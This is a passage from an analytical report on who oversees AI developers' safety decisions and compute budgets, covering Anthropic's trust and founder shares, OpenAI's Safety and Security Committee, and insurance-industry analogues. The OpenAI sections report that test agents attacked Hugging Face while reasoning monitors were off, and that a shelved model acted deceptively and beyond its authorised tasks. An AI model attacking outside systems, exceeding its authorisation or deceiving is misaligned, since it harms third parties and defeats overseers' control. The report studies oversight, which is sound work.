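The founders also own Class A shares. Their holdings on 30 September, as listed by Financial Express, total about 1.7 billion shares, or a little over 9% of the company at the offer price and a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Together with the Class F votes, these shares give the seven founders about 55% of general votes, or somewhat more when the non-voting Class N shares are excluded.

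Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's comparison of Anthropic's seven draft filings, found that founder control was added after the first draft, which had no founder share and left control with the trust. It also found no expiry date for Class F, the founder share, though the class can end in other ways, such as the departure of most founders. Libnanews reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, the company takes the share back after a further 450 days without paying for it. The trust would keep its right to choose directors, and Class A holders would decide everything else.

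### The seven directors

The board has seven seats, and loops recorded who filled them on 7 October 2026. Before the listing, common shareholders elected two of the three directors outside the trust's control, and preferred shareholders elected the third. Since the listing, Class F shareholders have been able to decide the elections for all three seats on their own.

| Seats | Who elects them since the listing | Directors in October 2026 |
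|---|---|---|
| Four | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |
| Three | Shareholders generally, with Class F decisive | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi |

Jay Kreps resigned in May, and by early October the trust had not replaced him. For at least four months, the trust did not fully use its right to elect a majority of the board, leaving three directors it had elected and three others. The even split mattered because, under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had voted to double the safety share and the other three had voted against, Dario Amodei would have decided.

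According to press reports, the trust nominates the seventh director, but a committee that the founders are expected to control must consent. If those reports are right, the trust can freely choose only three directors, the same number as the founders, and the seventh would have to be acceptable to both sides. That could produce a respected neutral director, but it could also keep the seat empty, which would help the chief executive if his tie-breaking vote survived the listing.

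The founders have a voice in nominations in any case. The trust is independent and was supposed to check Anthropic's executives, but because it elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that only independent directors may sit on its nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to a Reuters report on the filing, carried by KSL.

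### How the trust could be overruled or ended

The 2023 design allowed material changes to the trust in three ways. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, under a "failsafe", the shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority voted for it, and the required supermajority was to rise over time.

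Accounts of that majority differ. The Longterm Wiki, a reference site, puts it at 75% of voting power until November 2025. The site used an AI model to check its entry against a source document, and the check found that this was only one of two alternative routes and that the 75% excluded some classes of shares. Press accounts mention 85%, which would fit a threshold that rises. But loops found no override in the September 2026 charter, which requires the trust's consent to convert its Class T stock into ordinary shares. He inferred that any power to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. That agreement could contain the 85% rule, so the accounts may be compatible.

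Who could end the trust depends on whether an 85% threshold would count the founders' special share. If it did, the other shareholders could not end the trust without the founders, because together they have less than half of the votes. The founders would start with about 55% and need roughly two-thirds of everyone else's votes to end it. If only Class A shares counted, the founders would have less than a tenth of the votes, and any group with more than 15% could block a vote to end the trust.

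Mowshowitz reads the October filing as giving the founders a stronger power, concluding that they "can overrule" the trust if the employees join them. This fits what is known of Class E shares, which have no economic rights. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that these shares let employees vote on specified protections. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees could together remove the company's main independent check. The Harvard chapter on amoral drift warned about pressure from employees with a large interest in profits. Class E might still help the trust in a dispute over safety, since the founders would have to win over the staff, including safety researchers.

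Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. KSL reports that if someone not bound by the company's mission obtained the share, the directors would still have to follow provisions on the public benefit purpose. This gives a safety budget only weak protection, because the purpose doesn't specify how much to spend on safety.

### The board's safety and risk committee

The members of the board's safety and risk committee in October were Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Both hold seats that the trust controls, so the trustees could replace the whole committee. Neither man made his career in AI safety, but running a drug company gives Narasimhan experience of spending heavily on tests before a product can be sold.

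No known published charter gives Anthropic's committee a say over budgets or compute. It is unclear from its name whether the committee can approve a release, demand figures or only discuss them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can at least halt a release. Anthropic's committee could usefully review the safety share if the board told management to report the figure to it every quarter, though the full board would still have to approve the budget.

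### What a trustee could do about a low safety share

Suppose a trustee suspects that safety work gets 3% of Anthropic's total compute and thinks it should get 6%. She would first need to find out the real figure. An agreement with the company lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, so they could probably ask for an analyst's time as well as records. Morley and colleagues report that the company may refuse for certain purposes, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. Anthropic would struggle to justify refusing to share a total of chip-hours, because the total contains no customer information and the company needs such records to run its shared pool. A dispute over which work counts as safety could last longer.

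Once she has the figure, she needs other trustees to agree. If the trust decides by simple majority, she must persuade two of her four colleagues. The trustees can then give advice, since Anthropic describes their role as selecting directors and "advising the Board and leadership". Management may reject the advice, and no known rule requires it to explain why.

Management might also argue that dividing compute is a matter of strategy and therefore outside the trust's remit. Popular AI notes that the prospectus denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy, and in 2023 Anthropic did not expect them to intervene in its ordinary commercial strategy. But Anthropic's own example of a proper concern for the trust was ensuring that leaders have reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against attack by states, rather than putting first place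 in the market above everything else. A trustee could fairly answer that such testing requires compute, so the trust has a legitimate interest in how compute is divided.

If advice fails, the trustees can take the dispute to the directors they elected, but they cannot tell those directors how to vote. A director who honestly thinks 3% is enough may vote for it, and the PBC duty gives nobody a clear basis for calling him wrong. The trustees could then remove him and elect someone else. They would need all four of their directors to agree with them, because three votes out of seven is not a majority.

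A united board majority could require a 6% minimum and replace a chief executive who ignored it. The trust cannot replace the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Its formal influence ends with the board's vote. Executives would still choose which teams received the chips and what to label as safety work, and trustees who disliked the result could only make more requests and replace more directors.

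The trust probably could not sue over how the company balances interests either, because its single share has no economic value and is unlikely to meet the minimum stake for such a suit.

The whole process could take months, while a model release might be a few weeks away. Removing directors over three percentage points of compute would also alarm investors and staff, and the founders might respond by seeking to overrule the trust. Executives know this, so they can ignore a mild complaint. The threat of removal is more credible when a board has neglected safety for years than when it has passed one disappointing budget.

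Trustees could use their power more easily, and without confrontation, when they fill a board seat. They could look for a candidate who understands compute budgets and intends to ask at every meeting what share goes to safety. A director has a much stronger claim to budget papers than a trustee does. This approach depends on the trustees caring about how compute is divided before a dispute arises, and there is no public evidence that they have chosen directors on that basis.

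### Anthropic's case for the structure

Anthropic argues that the trust gives directors a reason to consider the public when the stakes are highest, without interfering in ordinary business. In 2023 the company called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend it to others. That caution helps explain the failsafe, which provides a way to repair the trust if it was badly designed.

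In its filing, Anthropic justifies Class F by calling its seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since. The chief executive has only one of seven votes in Founder LLC, so power is spread more widely than at SpaceX, where it is concentrated in Elon Musk.

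Anthropic has a good argument that its structure helps protect it from takeovers, the danger that Hart and Zingales described. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Musk's very high offer even if they distrusted him. PBC directors, by contrast, may weigh other interests against the price. At Anthropic, a hostile bidder who bought every Class A share not owned by the founders would still lack a majority of general votes and could not remove the trust's directors.

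This argument is much weaker when applied to the division of compute. The founders include the chief executive, the president and the chief compute officer, so Class F protects the people who already decide how compute is divided. With less pressure from shareholders, they may give more of it to safety or, equally, to the next model. Popular AI accepts that the structure could protect long-term research but objects that it leaves decisions on safety and access to a small group for years.

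### What investors and safety advocates object to

Investors object mainly to paying for shares that give them no control. Anthropic warned that Class A buyers cannot change the outcome "regardless of how they vote", and that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests in the short, medium or long term. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, citing CNBC, also reports the company's warning that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders. Once Class F is gone, the board is due to split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. Companies once used this structure to resist takeovers, but most large American ones have since dropped it.

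Founder control can also be bad for safety. According to The Straits Times, Meta for years resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August it agreed to pay up to $18 billion over the issue. A founder with enough votes could ignore those shareholders. Similarly, Anthropic's shareholders could ask for a published safety share, and four founders could defeat the proposal.

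People bought shares despite these objections. Founder control is familiar in the technology industry, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces parts of the design to existing companies, including the New York Times. Investors may have demanded a somewhat lower price because of the votes they lacked, but Anthropic still raised money, so it had little commercial reason to offer them more voting power.

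Some safety advocates think the structure gives investors too much influence and the public too little. According to one critique, summarized in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What could be more topical on the EAF*, the trust and the board are weak, opaque and influenced by investors, and at least one director chosen by the trust shows no visible concern with risks to human survival. The critique also suggests that the need to raise money and keep up with competitors drives the company's decisions more than its formal safety rules do. Class F weakens the complaint about investors, since outside shareholders now have little power over the board, but a company that needs to keep raising money still has to please them.

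The complaint about opacity has a firmer basis. In early October, loops called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement. The trust seems to be a party to the voting agreement, which might bind it to appoint directors in certain ways. The documents would help show whether the trustees can freely choose four directors and who can take that power away. A trustee would need to know both before contesting the safety share, as would staff or outsiders hoping for her help.

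## How the oversight bodies acted when they were tested

The best-known tests of these oversight bodies were disputes about who controlled a company, who led it and when it could release a model. No oversight body is known to have changed a budget or a division of compute in any of these disputes, so a trustee who wanted more compute for safety would have no example to follow.

These four cases can show what is possible, but not how often it happens. Outsiders mostly hear about open conflicts. If a committee quietly persuaded executives to set aside more chips for a test, nobody outside would know. A committee that never blocks anything may be weak, or executives may bring it only the proposals they expect it to accept. Most of the accounts also come from interested parties, including former directors, the companies and campaigners who opposed OpenAI's restructuring.

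### DeepMind's talks with Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had negotiated for years after the sale to give it an independent legal structure. One option was a form that nonprofits use. The founders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build.

DeepMind's founders could ask for an independent board or threaten to leave, but they had little power to insist because Google owned and funded the laboratory. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, according to its accounts, and its parent group wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. The founders were well informed, since they knew the research better than anyone at Google, but an independent board would have needed either a new source of money and chips or a parent company willing to pay for work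 it no longer controlled.

Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told staff in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the talks, and the proposed terms are not public, so it is unclear whether the independent board would have controlled DeepMind's budget. The founders probably had their best chance to secure an independent board in 2014, when Google still needed their agreement to buy the company.

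### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power that DeepMind's founders wanted. In November 2023 it controlled the company and could dismiss the chief executive without any investor's approval. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars and supplied most of OpenAI's computing power, but it had no seat on the board.

On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. One of the four, Helen Toner, said in an interview the next year that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the dismissal, replied that an outside law firm's review had found that the decision was not based on concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner and Taylor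 could both be right, because directors who cannot rely on what a chief executive tells them have a reason to dismiss him, whatever the subject. But if Taylor is right, the dismissal is weak evidence of how a board behaves when it thinks a product is dangerous.

The directors gave the staff little explanation. On 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman to lead a new research group, and its chief technology officer offered OpenAI's employees jobs at the same pay. Gioino reports that nearly all of them threatened to leave. Microsoft's offer made the threat credible because staff could keep their salaries and the new group would have had access to Microsoft's chips.

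Employees also had a financial stake in Altman's return. OpenAI had been arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale in doubt. Moving to Microsoft would not have saved the sale, so the shares gave employees more reason to want Altman back than to leave. Microsoft's offer gave them a way to press for his return. It is unclear how much the shares and the offer each influenced employees, since many may have acted out of loyalty.

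Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Fried told Gioino that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it", because Altman is still in charge and many of the people most worried about safety have gone. That describes the outcome fairly, but Fried cannot show that safety would have done better if the directors had kept Altman. If the dismissal affected compute, it seems to have worked against the directors there too, since the Superalignment team's chip shortage reportedly got worse afterwards.

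### The Safety and Security Committee's delays

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, after a series of departures from its safety team, as Data Phoenix noted at the time. Altman was one of its first members. In September, Peters reported for The Verge that OpenAI was making it an independent oversight committee of the board, as the committee itself had recommended after a 90-day review. Altman was no longer a member. Zico Kolter chaired the committee, and the other members were Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman and Adam D'Angelo, the only director who had voted to dismiss Altman and stayed on the board.

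OpenAI's leaders brief the committee on the safety tests before each major release, and the committee can then hold the release back. Kolter testified about its use of this power in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain, he said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model, and that its questions or requests for more data had delayed releases on many other occasions. He also said there had been no pushback. The campaign considers this encouraging but notes that details are missing, including when and why the committee stepped in.

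Kolter's account carries some weight because he gave it under oath, but he was describing his own committee's work. Executives' lack of pushback may mean that they respect the committee, or that it asks only for delays they can easily accept. The informal delays may have moved some resources toward safety testing, since any extra tests the committee requests before reviewing a model require staff and chips. That shift would apply only to models close to release, and nobody has published an amount.

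### The attack on Hugging Face

The SSC's most serious test came in July 2026, when unreleased AI agents that OpenAI was still evaluating attacked Hugging Face. The committee's remit covers evaluation as well as release.

OpenAI's staff had several warnings. Not For Private Gain's September review, which draws partly on the company's own technical report, gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
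|---|---|
| May | A team notices unexpected activity by test agents but does not understand its significance |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to the evaluation but advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

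OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had made it public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them. The monitors that check models' reasoning had not been running on these evaluations. The warnings probably looked less clear to staff at the time than they do in hindsight, but OpenAI chose to restart the evaluations three days after a crash.

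It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier incidents. If nobody did, its power to stop a risky practice was of no use in June. If the committee was told, it either let the evaluations continue or failed to stop them. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI how it kept the committee informed. The campaign treats the attack as a reason to doubt that the company followed the mission-only rule, but staff can also make a careless decision without thinking about shareholders.

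After the attack, the committee had a clearer role. OpenAI (2026) announced that it was reviewing the incident "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee", and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) the same. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check the facts, and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the models' behaviour. OpenAI wrote frankly about its mistakes in the technical report it published on 26 August, which is some evidence that the review was serious, but the committee has not published findings of its own.

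In September OpenAI introduced a procedure for future cases. Employees can flag an incident, and safety and alignment teams will investigate it before OpenAI decides whether to disclose it, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The article mentions no role for the SSC. If the committee has none, it will still depend on management to learn of warnings like those in June.

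### Who supports the committee

Following up on such warnings takes time, and the SSC's members are part-time directors. The foundation has hired people to run its grant programmes, but it has no known staff to help the SSC oversee the company. Not For Private Gain has criticised this, and OpenAI is not known to have replied. Taylor's testimony that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" may explain why the foundation hired for grants first, but not how the SSC is supposed to check the company's work.

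Christiano, who joined the SSC in September, wrote that he hoped to provide expertise and assistance "in a critical moment", but one more part-time member, however expert, cannot follow hundreds of tests. He also wrote that the world should judge OpenAI and other developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, yet outsiders can verify very little of the SSC's own conduct.

Outside evaluators could give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) evidence that had not passed through management, if the committee received their findings directly. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce began work inside the company in November 2026 to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The SSC would still need someone with the time to read their findings and ask further questions.

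### Who decided on the pauses

OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times after the attack. Its announcements of these decisions usually say "we" and do not name the SSC.

| When in 2026 | Decision | Who announced or explained it |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stop research runs in which advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | OpenAI |
| By 18 August | Pause some training for two weeks and hold the largest planned run | OpenAI |
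| 28 August | Restart the large run | OpenAI |
| 3 September | Release GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| September | Pause training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI, in an essay also credited to Altman and Brockman |
| 28 September | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems |

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. It slowed down because of the attack and early evidence about Astra, a model then in development. On 7 August, the company had announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, its highest risk level for cyberattacks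 (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI, 2026).

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical level, and it judged the safeguards good enough for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The SSC may well have approved the release, because its approval right would normally cover it, but no approval was announced. Not For Private Gain also found a procedural gap that the committee might have been expected to notice. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, called for an update before any model reached the Critical level, but OpenAI gave Astra that designation without making the update. The company had promised the update on 18 August and had added safeguards in the meantime, so it was acting on the risk, but without the written standard it had planned.

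These decisions moved compute as well as delaying its use. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much inference compute as the work being monitored. Because that percentage is measured against the monitored work alone, it isn't comparable with OpenAI's 2023 pledge and doesn't show that safety received a fifth of the company's compute. It is still a rare published figure for how much compute a safety measure uses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company extended the monitoring to customers' use of Astra whenever the model uses tools, "with significant compute cost". Monitoring also burdens users when it wrongly stops their work.

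OpenAI also had to decide which paused projects could restart first on the new systems under the stricter security rules, and it gave priority to safety and alignment work. This is close to the kind of decision an allocation body would make, since it determined which researchers got a scarce resource first. As far as is publicly known, management made it alone. Executives can evidently put safety first after a frightening accident, but it is less clear what they would do in an ordinary quarter.

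OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra had a more obvious commercial cost. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September. It had planned an October launch and was expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. Jain explained the reasons, but it is not known whether Jain, Altman or the SSC made the final decision.

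Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the "seemingly unilateral" decision but objects to a private company making it. This objection would apply even if the SSC had cast the deciding vote, because it concerns the absence of outside authority. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI said in an essay published around 1 December that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it often does not know whether rivals follow similar standards. OpenAI's executives have an interest in describing that disadvantage as large, and the company has published no estimate of it.

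### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has not faced a comparable public confrontation. Almost all of the trustees' known actions are appointments. Little is publicly known about their meetings, including whether they ask for figures on safety spending or compute.

Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust now formed a majority of the board. Jay Kreps's resignation on 22 May ended that majority after 38 days. It was unclear which directors Anthropic was counting. Kingston, a business ethics professor writing on an online forum, noted that the company had not said the trust had chosen Chris Liddell, and concluded that it was probably counting its president, Daniela Amodei. That would mean the trust's first majority included one of the executives the trust was supposed to oversee. The October list compiled by loops instead puts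 Liddell in one of the trust's seats and Amodei in one of the shareholders'.

The trustees have also changed quickly. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reports that Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined in January 2026 as two of the founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, finished their terms. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* still listed Cuéllar as a trustee then, but Kingston later found only three trustees: Bernanke, Richard Fontaine and the chair, Neil Buddy Shah. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined on 21 October. That apparently made four trustees, one fewer than the trust is designed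 to have.

The trustees have experience in economic policy, national security, global health and science. Kingston thinks they have less expertise in alignment and the loss of human control over AI, although Bernanke has endorsed a book warning about that danger. This gap could matter in a dispute over compute. A former central banker can easily ask why a budget fell, but may need help to judge whether the remaining tests are enough. High turnover makes this harder, because each new trustee has to learn how the company divides its resources before they can notice that a figure looks wrong.

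Anthropic's trustees reportedly encouraged the company to limit the release of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, which it gave only to selected organisations in April 2026. This is the only reported case of the trustees influencing a product, and the evidence is thin because neither Anthropic nor any named trustee is known to have confirmed it. Even if the report is true, it shows only that the trustees gave advice and management followed it, perhaps because executives already agreed.

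Anthropic also had commercial reasons for caution. Fortune (2026) suggested in April that Mythos might be too expensive, as well as too dangerous, to sell at scale in its existing form, citing early estimates that Anthropic might charge participants about five times as much for Mythos as for its predecessor, Opus. A wide release could also have taken chips from customers who were already complaining about poor service. The trustees' reported advice and the shortage of compute were therefore both reasons to limit the release, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more. Anthropic promised to cover the first $100 million of participants' costs, which was a choice about resources as well as safety, but there is no public evidence that the trustees had any part in it.

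## What comparable bodies in other industries have achieved

No oversight body at an AI developer is known to have changed a budget. In some other industries, boards and committees have for decades overseen how money is divided, and regulators, courts and economists have studied the results. The closest comparison is the with-profits committee, which advises a British life insurer on fairness between shareholders and the customers who share in its profits. American mutual fund boards, Danish foundations that own companies and the independent board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's are looser comparisons.

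### How a with-profits fund divides its surplus

A with-profits policy is a long-term insurance or savings contract. Customers pay premiums into a pooled fund, and the insurer invests the money and shares out profits by adding bonuses to their policies, usually once a year. The insurer decides how large the bonuses are, and typically holds back part of the return in good years to keep bonuses steadier in bad ones.

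Over the decades, many insurers accumulated more in these funds than they expected to pay to existing customers. The extra money, called the inherited estate, protects the fund against losses, but it is hard to say who deserves it. Many of the customers whose premiums helped build it have died or cashed in their policies, and current customers and shareholders both hope for a share.

Insurers with shareholders customarily give 90% of what they distribute to policyholders and 10% to shareholders, so shareholders cannot take a bonus without giving policyholders nine times as much.

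The ratio does not determine how much the insurer distributes each year or which costs it deducts first. A fixed ratio therefore moves much of the conflict from the division itself to the accounts used to calculate it. Customers whose policies end before a large distribution may miss out on it. If an insurer charges the fund £10 million for something its shareholders should have paid for, the shareholders save £10 million and lose only £1 million of later distributions, so they are £9 million better off at the policyholders' expense.

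### What the rulebook gives the committee

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how British insurers treat their customers. *COBS 20.5 With-profits governance*, a chapter of the FCA's rulebook, requires an insurer to appoint a committee for each with-profits fund. If the insurer's board thinks a fund is small or simple enough, it may instead appoint an independent person or one or more non-executive directors. A committee needs at least three members, and the FCA expects it to meet at least once a quarter.

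The insurer must publish the committee's terms of reference on its website. The terms must require the committee to advise the board on how the insurer manages the fund and whether it has dealt effectively with conflicts between policyholders and shareholders. The committee must also consider whether the fund has a surplus, whether the insurer should distribute or keep it, and what costs the fund bears. It gives its view on candidates for with-profits actuary, the specialist who advises the insurer on the fund, and assesses the actuary's work each year.

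The rules are weaker on independence. The insurer's board decides whether a committee member is independent, even though the committee reviews the board's decisions. The FCA expects the board to consider several warning signs, such as employment at the firm in the past five years, a recent business relationship or participation in a share option scheme. The board may still judge someone with these ties independent if it states its reasons.

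The committee's resources are better protected. The insurer must give the committee what it reasonably needs, including access to relevant employees, and it should be able to get outside professional advice at the insurer's expense. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by comparison, has no known staff of its own.

The board can reject the committee's advice, but if it departs from the advice materially, it must set out its reasons in full and give the committee a reasonable time to reply. It must then consider the reply and, where appropriate, give further reasons if it still disagrees. If the committee considers the matter significant enough, it can require the board to notify the FCA. The FCA expects this only in exceptional cases. It also expects insurers to keep full records of the committee's requests and the board's reasons, so it could examine a dispute years later.

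This is a form of comply or explain in which the explanation goes first to the committee, then sometimes to the regulator, and not necessarily to the public. If the committee also wants to send policyholders its own statement, in addition to the insurer's annual report, the insurer has to help it do so.

### What the regulator found in 2019

The FCA's *Review of the fair treatment of with-profits customers* (2019) tested how these arrangements worked at eight insurers holding about 80% of with-profits assets. The whole market was then worth about £274 billion, down from £426 billion in 2001, and many funds no longer took new customers. The regulator read the insurers' documents, studied particular decisions and questioned the firms.

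Most of the insurers took reasonable care, and the FCA found no evidence of actual harm to customers in most of the cases that worried it. All eight insurers had structures that met the rules on paper, but for some decisions the FCA found little evidence that anyone had seriously challenged management.

The most common weakness was in run-off plans. An insurer that closes a fund to new customers must plan how to pay out everything fairly as the remaining policies end. If it is too cautious, the last few customers may receive an unfairly large share of the estate. Most firms with closed funds did not use their plans as the FCA intended, and several had not updated them for up to ten years. One fund's committee focused on the current position and paid too little attention to how current decisions would affect later years.

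Several insurers had also skipped the required annual check for excess surplus. According to *Fair treatment of with-profits customers* (van der Ree, 2019), the insurer takes the higher of its regulatory capital requirement and an internal requirement based on its own appetite for risk, then adds whatever the fund needs to support new business. Any surplus above that total is excess. If a fund has a surplus of £500 million, a regulatory requirement of £300 million and an internal requirement of £400 million, and needs £20 million for new business, the excess is £80 million. If the insurer raises its internal requirement to £480 million, there is no excess.

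Some insurers chose the internal figure on "gut feel", according to van der Ree. Her employer, the consultancy Milliman, sells advice on these funds, so it benefits when insurers think they need more analysis. But the FCA also found internal requirements that firms could not justify. For four years, one insurer did not actively review how much of a fund's estate it was distributing, although the surplus was growing. The FCA saw a high risk that customers who left during those years had received less than their fair share.

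Where practices posed a higher risk to customers, the FCA identified poor challenge by senior staff and the board as a key cause. In one case, an insurer's own review indicated that a smaller fund had long paid charges well above the cost of running it. The with-profits actuary recommended no change, and the insurer's governance process did not challenge this. Some committees also met so soon before the board meeting that the board had little time to deal with their questions, some minutes recorded only the decision, and some funds seemed short of staff.

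Committees sometimes changed what customers paid. After one committee objected, the insurer offered the fund a discount on annuities. At another firm, the committee's challenges changed the fees the funds paid their investment manager, with some rising and others falling. The FCA gives no amounts, and the sums may have been small for a large insurer. These cases are still better evidence than exists for any AI developer's committee, because a regulator with access to the files linked changes in prices and fees to the committees' objections.

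The FCA's *Review of the fair treatment of with-profits customers* cannot show how much difference committees make overall, because it did not compare similar funds with and without them. It is also getting old, and has been labelled historical on its web page since August 2025. Forvis Mazars' *FCA multi-firm review of customer outcomes by smaller mutual life insurers* describes findings that the FCA shared in January 2026 on 13 smaller mutual insurers, some of which have with-profits customers. Those findings are less relevant to conflicts with shareholders, because mutual insurers have no shareholders.

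### The dispute over tax

Some insurers kept the 90:10 ratio but still shifted money to shareholders by using the inherited estate to pay the tax that shareholders owed on their tenth of a distribution. The consumer organisation Which? objected, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee examined the practice in its 2008 inquiry into inherited estates. Insurers pointed out that they had done this for many years and that the estate did not belong to current policyholders.

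With an illustrative tax rate of 25%, the tax on the shareholders' £10 million is £2.5 million.

| Who pays the tax | Policyholders receive now | Shareholders keep | Taken from the estate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | £90 million | £7.5 million | £0 |
| The inherited estate | £90 million | £10 million | £2.5 million |

Policyholders get the same bonus either way, so few would notice the difference. But if the insurer would eventually have distributed that £2.5 million of the estate 90:10, policyholders have lost £2.25 million. Under the FCA's rulebook, an insurer may charge a fund no more corporation tax than the fund would owe as a separate company. This limits the amount but does not determine who should pay it. Under the current rules, a committee could advise against such a charge and ask the board to tell the FCA, but it could not refuse the payment.

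An AI developer that had promised a fixed share for safety would face the same temptation. It could charge part of its electricity bill to the safety budget and still report the promised percentage every year. A committee that checked only the percentage would miss this, just as a policyholder who checked only the 90:10 ratio would miss the tax.

### Why AI users are in a weaker position than policyholders

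With-profits committees consider a question much like how an AI developer should divide its revenue and compute. Their quarterly timetable would also suit an AI developer, since OpenAI's executives have reviewed compute budgets every quarter. The procedure for rejecting a committee's advice would be easy to copy, but much of what makes it effective comes from outside the committee.

Policyholders' contracts entitle them to a share of the fund's profits, and an insurer that treats them unfairly may have to answer to a court or the FCA. People who pay for ChatGPT or Claude are buying a service and have no claim on the company's surplus or its chips. People whom a serious AI accident might harm may not have a contract at all. No regulator supervises how an AI developer divides its resources, so even if the developer's board followed every step of the insurance procedure and explained its refusal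 to a committee, the committee would have no regulator to notify.

AI users need less help than with-profits customers in one respect, because they can change supplier within minutes. The FCA worries about with-profits customers partly because the product is hard to understand, many of them are elderly, and they may struggle to find an equivalent policy elsewhere. An AI committee could therefore spend less time on prices and usage limits and more on safety, where users and the public have little influence.

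The insurance rules also depend on there being a surplus to divide. An insurer can eliminate its excess surplus by raising its own capital requirement, but a committee can compare that figure with the regulatory requirement. AI developers have no such benchmark. A company that wants to train a larger model can always use more chips, so management can say every year that nothing is left over.

### American mutual fund boards

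Directors of American mutual funds have more formal power than a with-profits committee, because the manager's fee needs their approval. A mutual fund is legally separate from the firm that manages it, but that firm usually set the fund up and employs the people who run it. The firm's fee comes out of investors' money. Under the Investment Company Act of 1940, the management contract can run for two years at first and must then be renewed at least once a year. A majority of the independent directors must vote for the contract and each renewal. The directors must request the information they reasonably need, and the manager must supply it.

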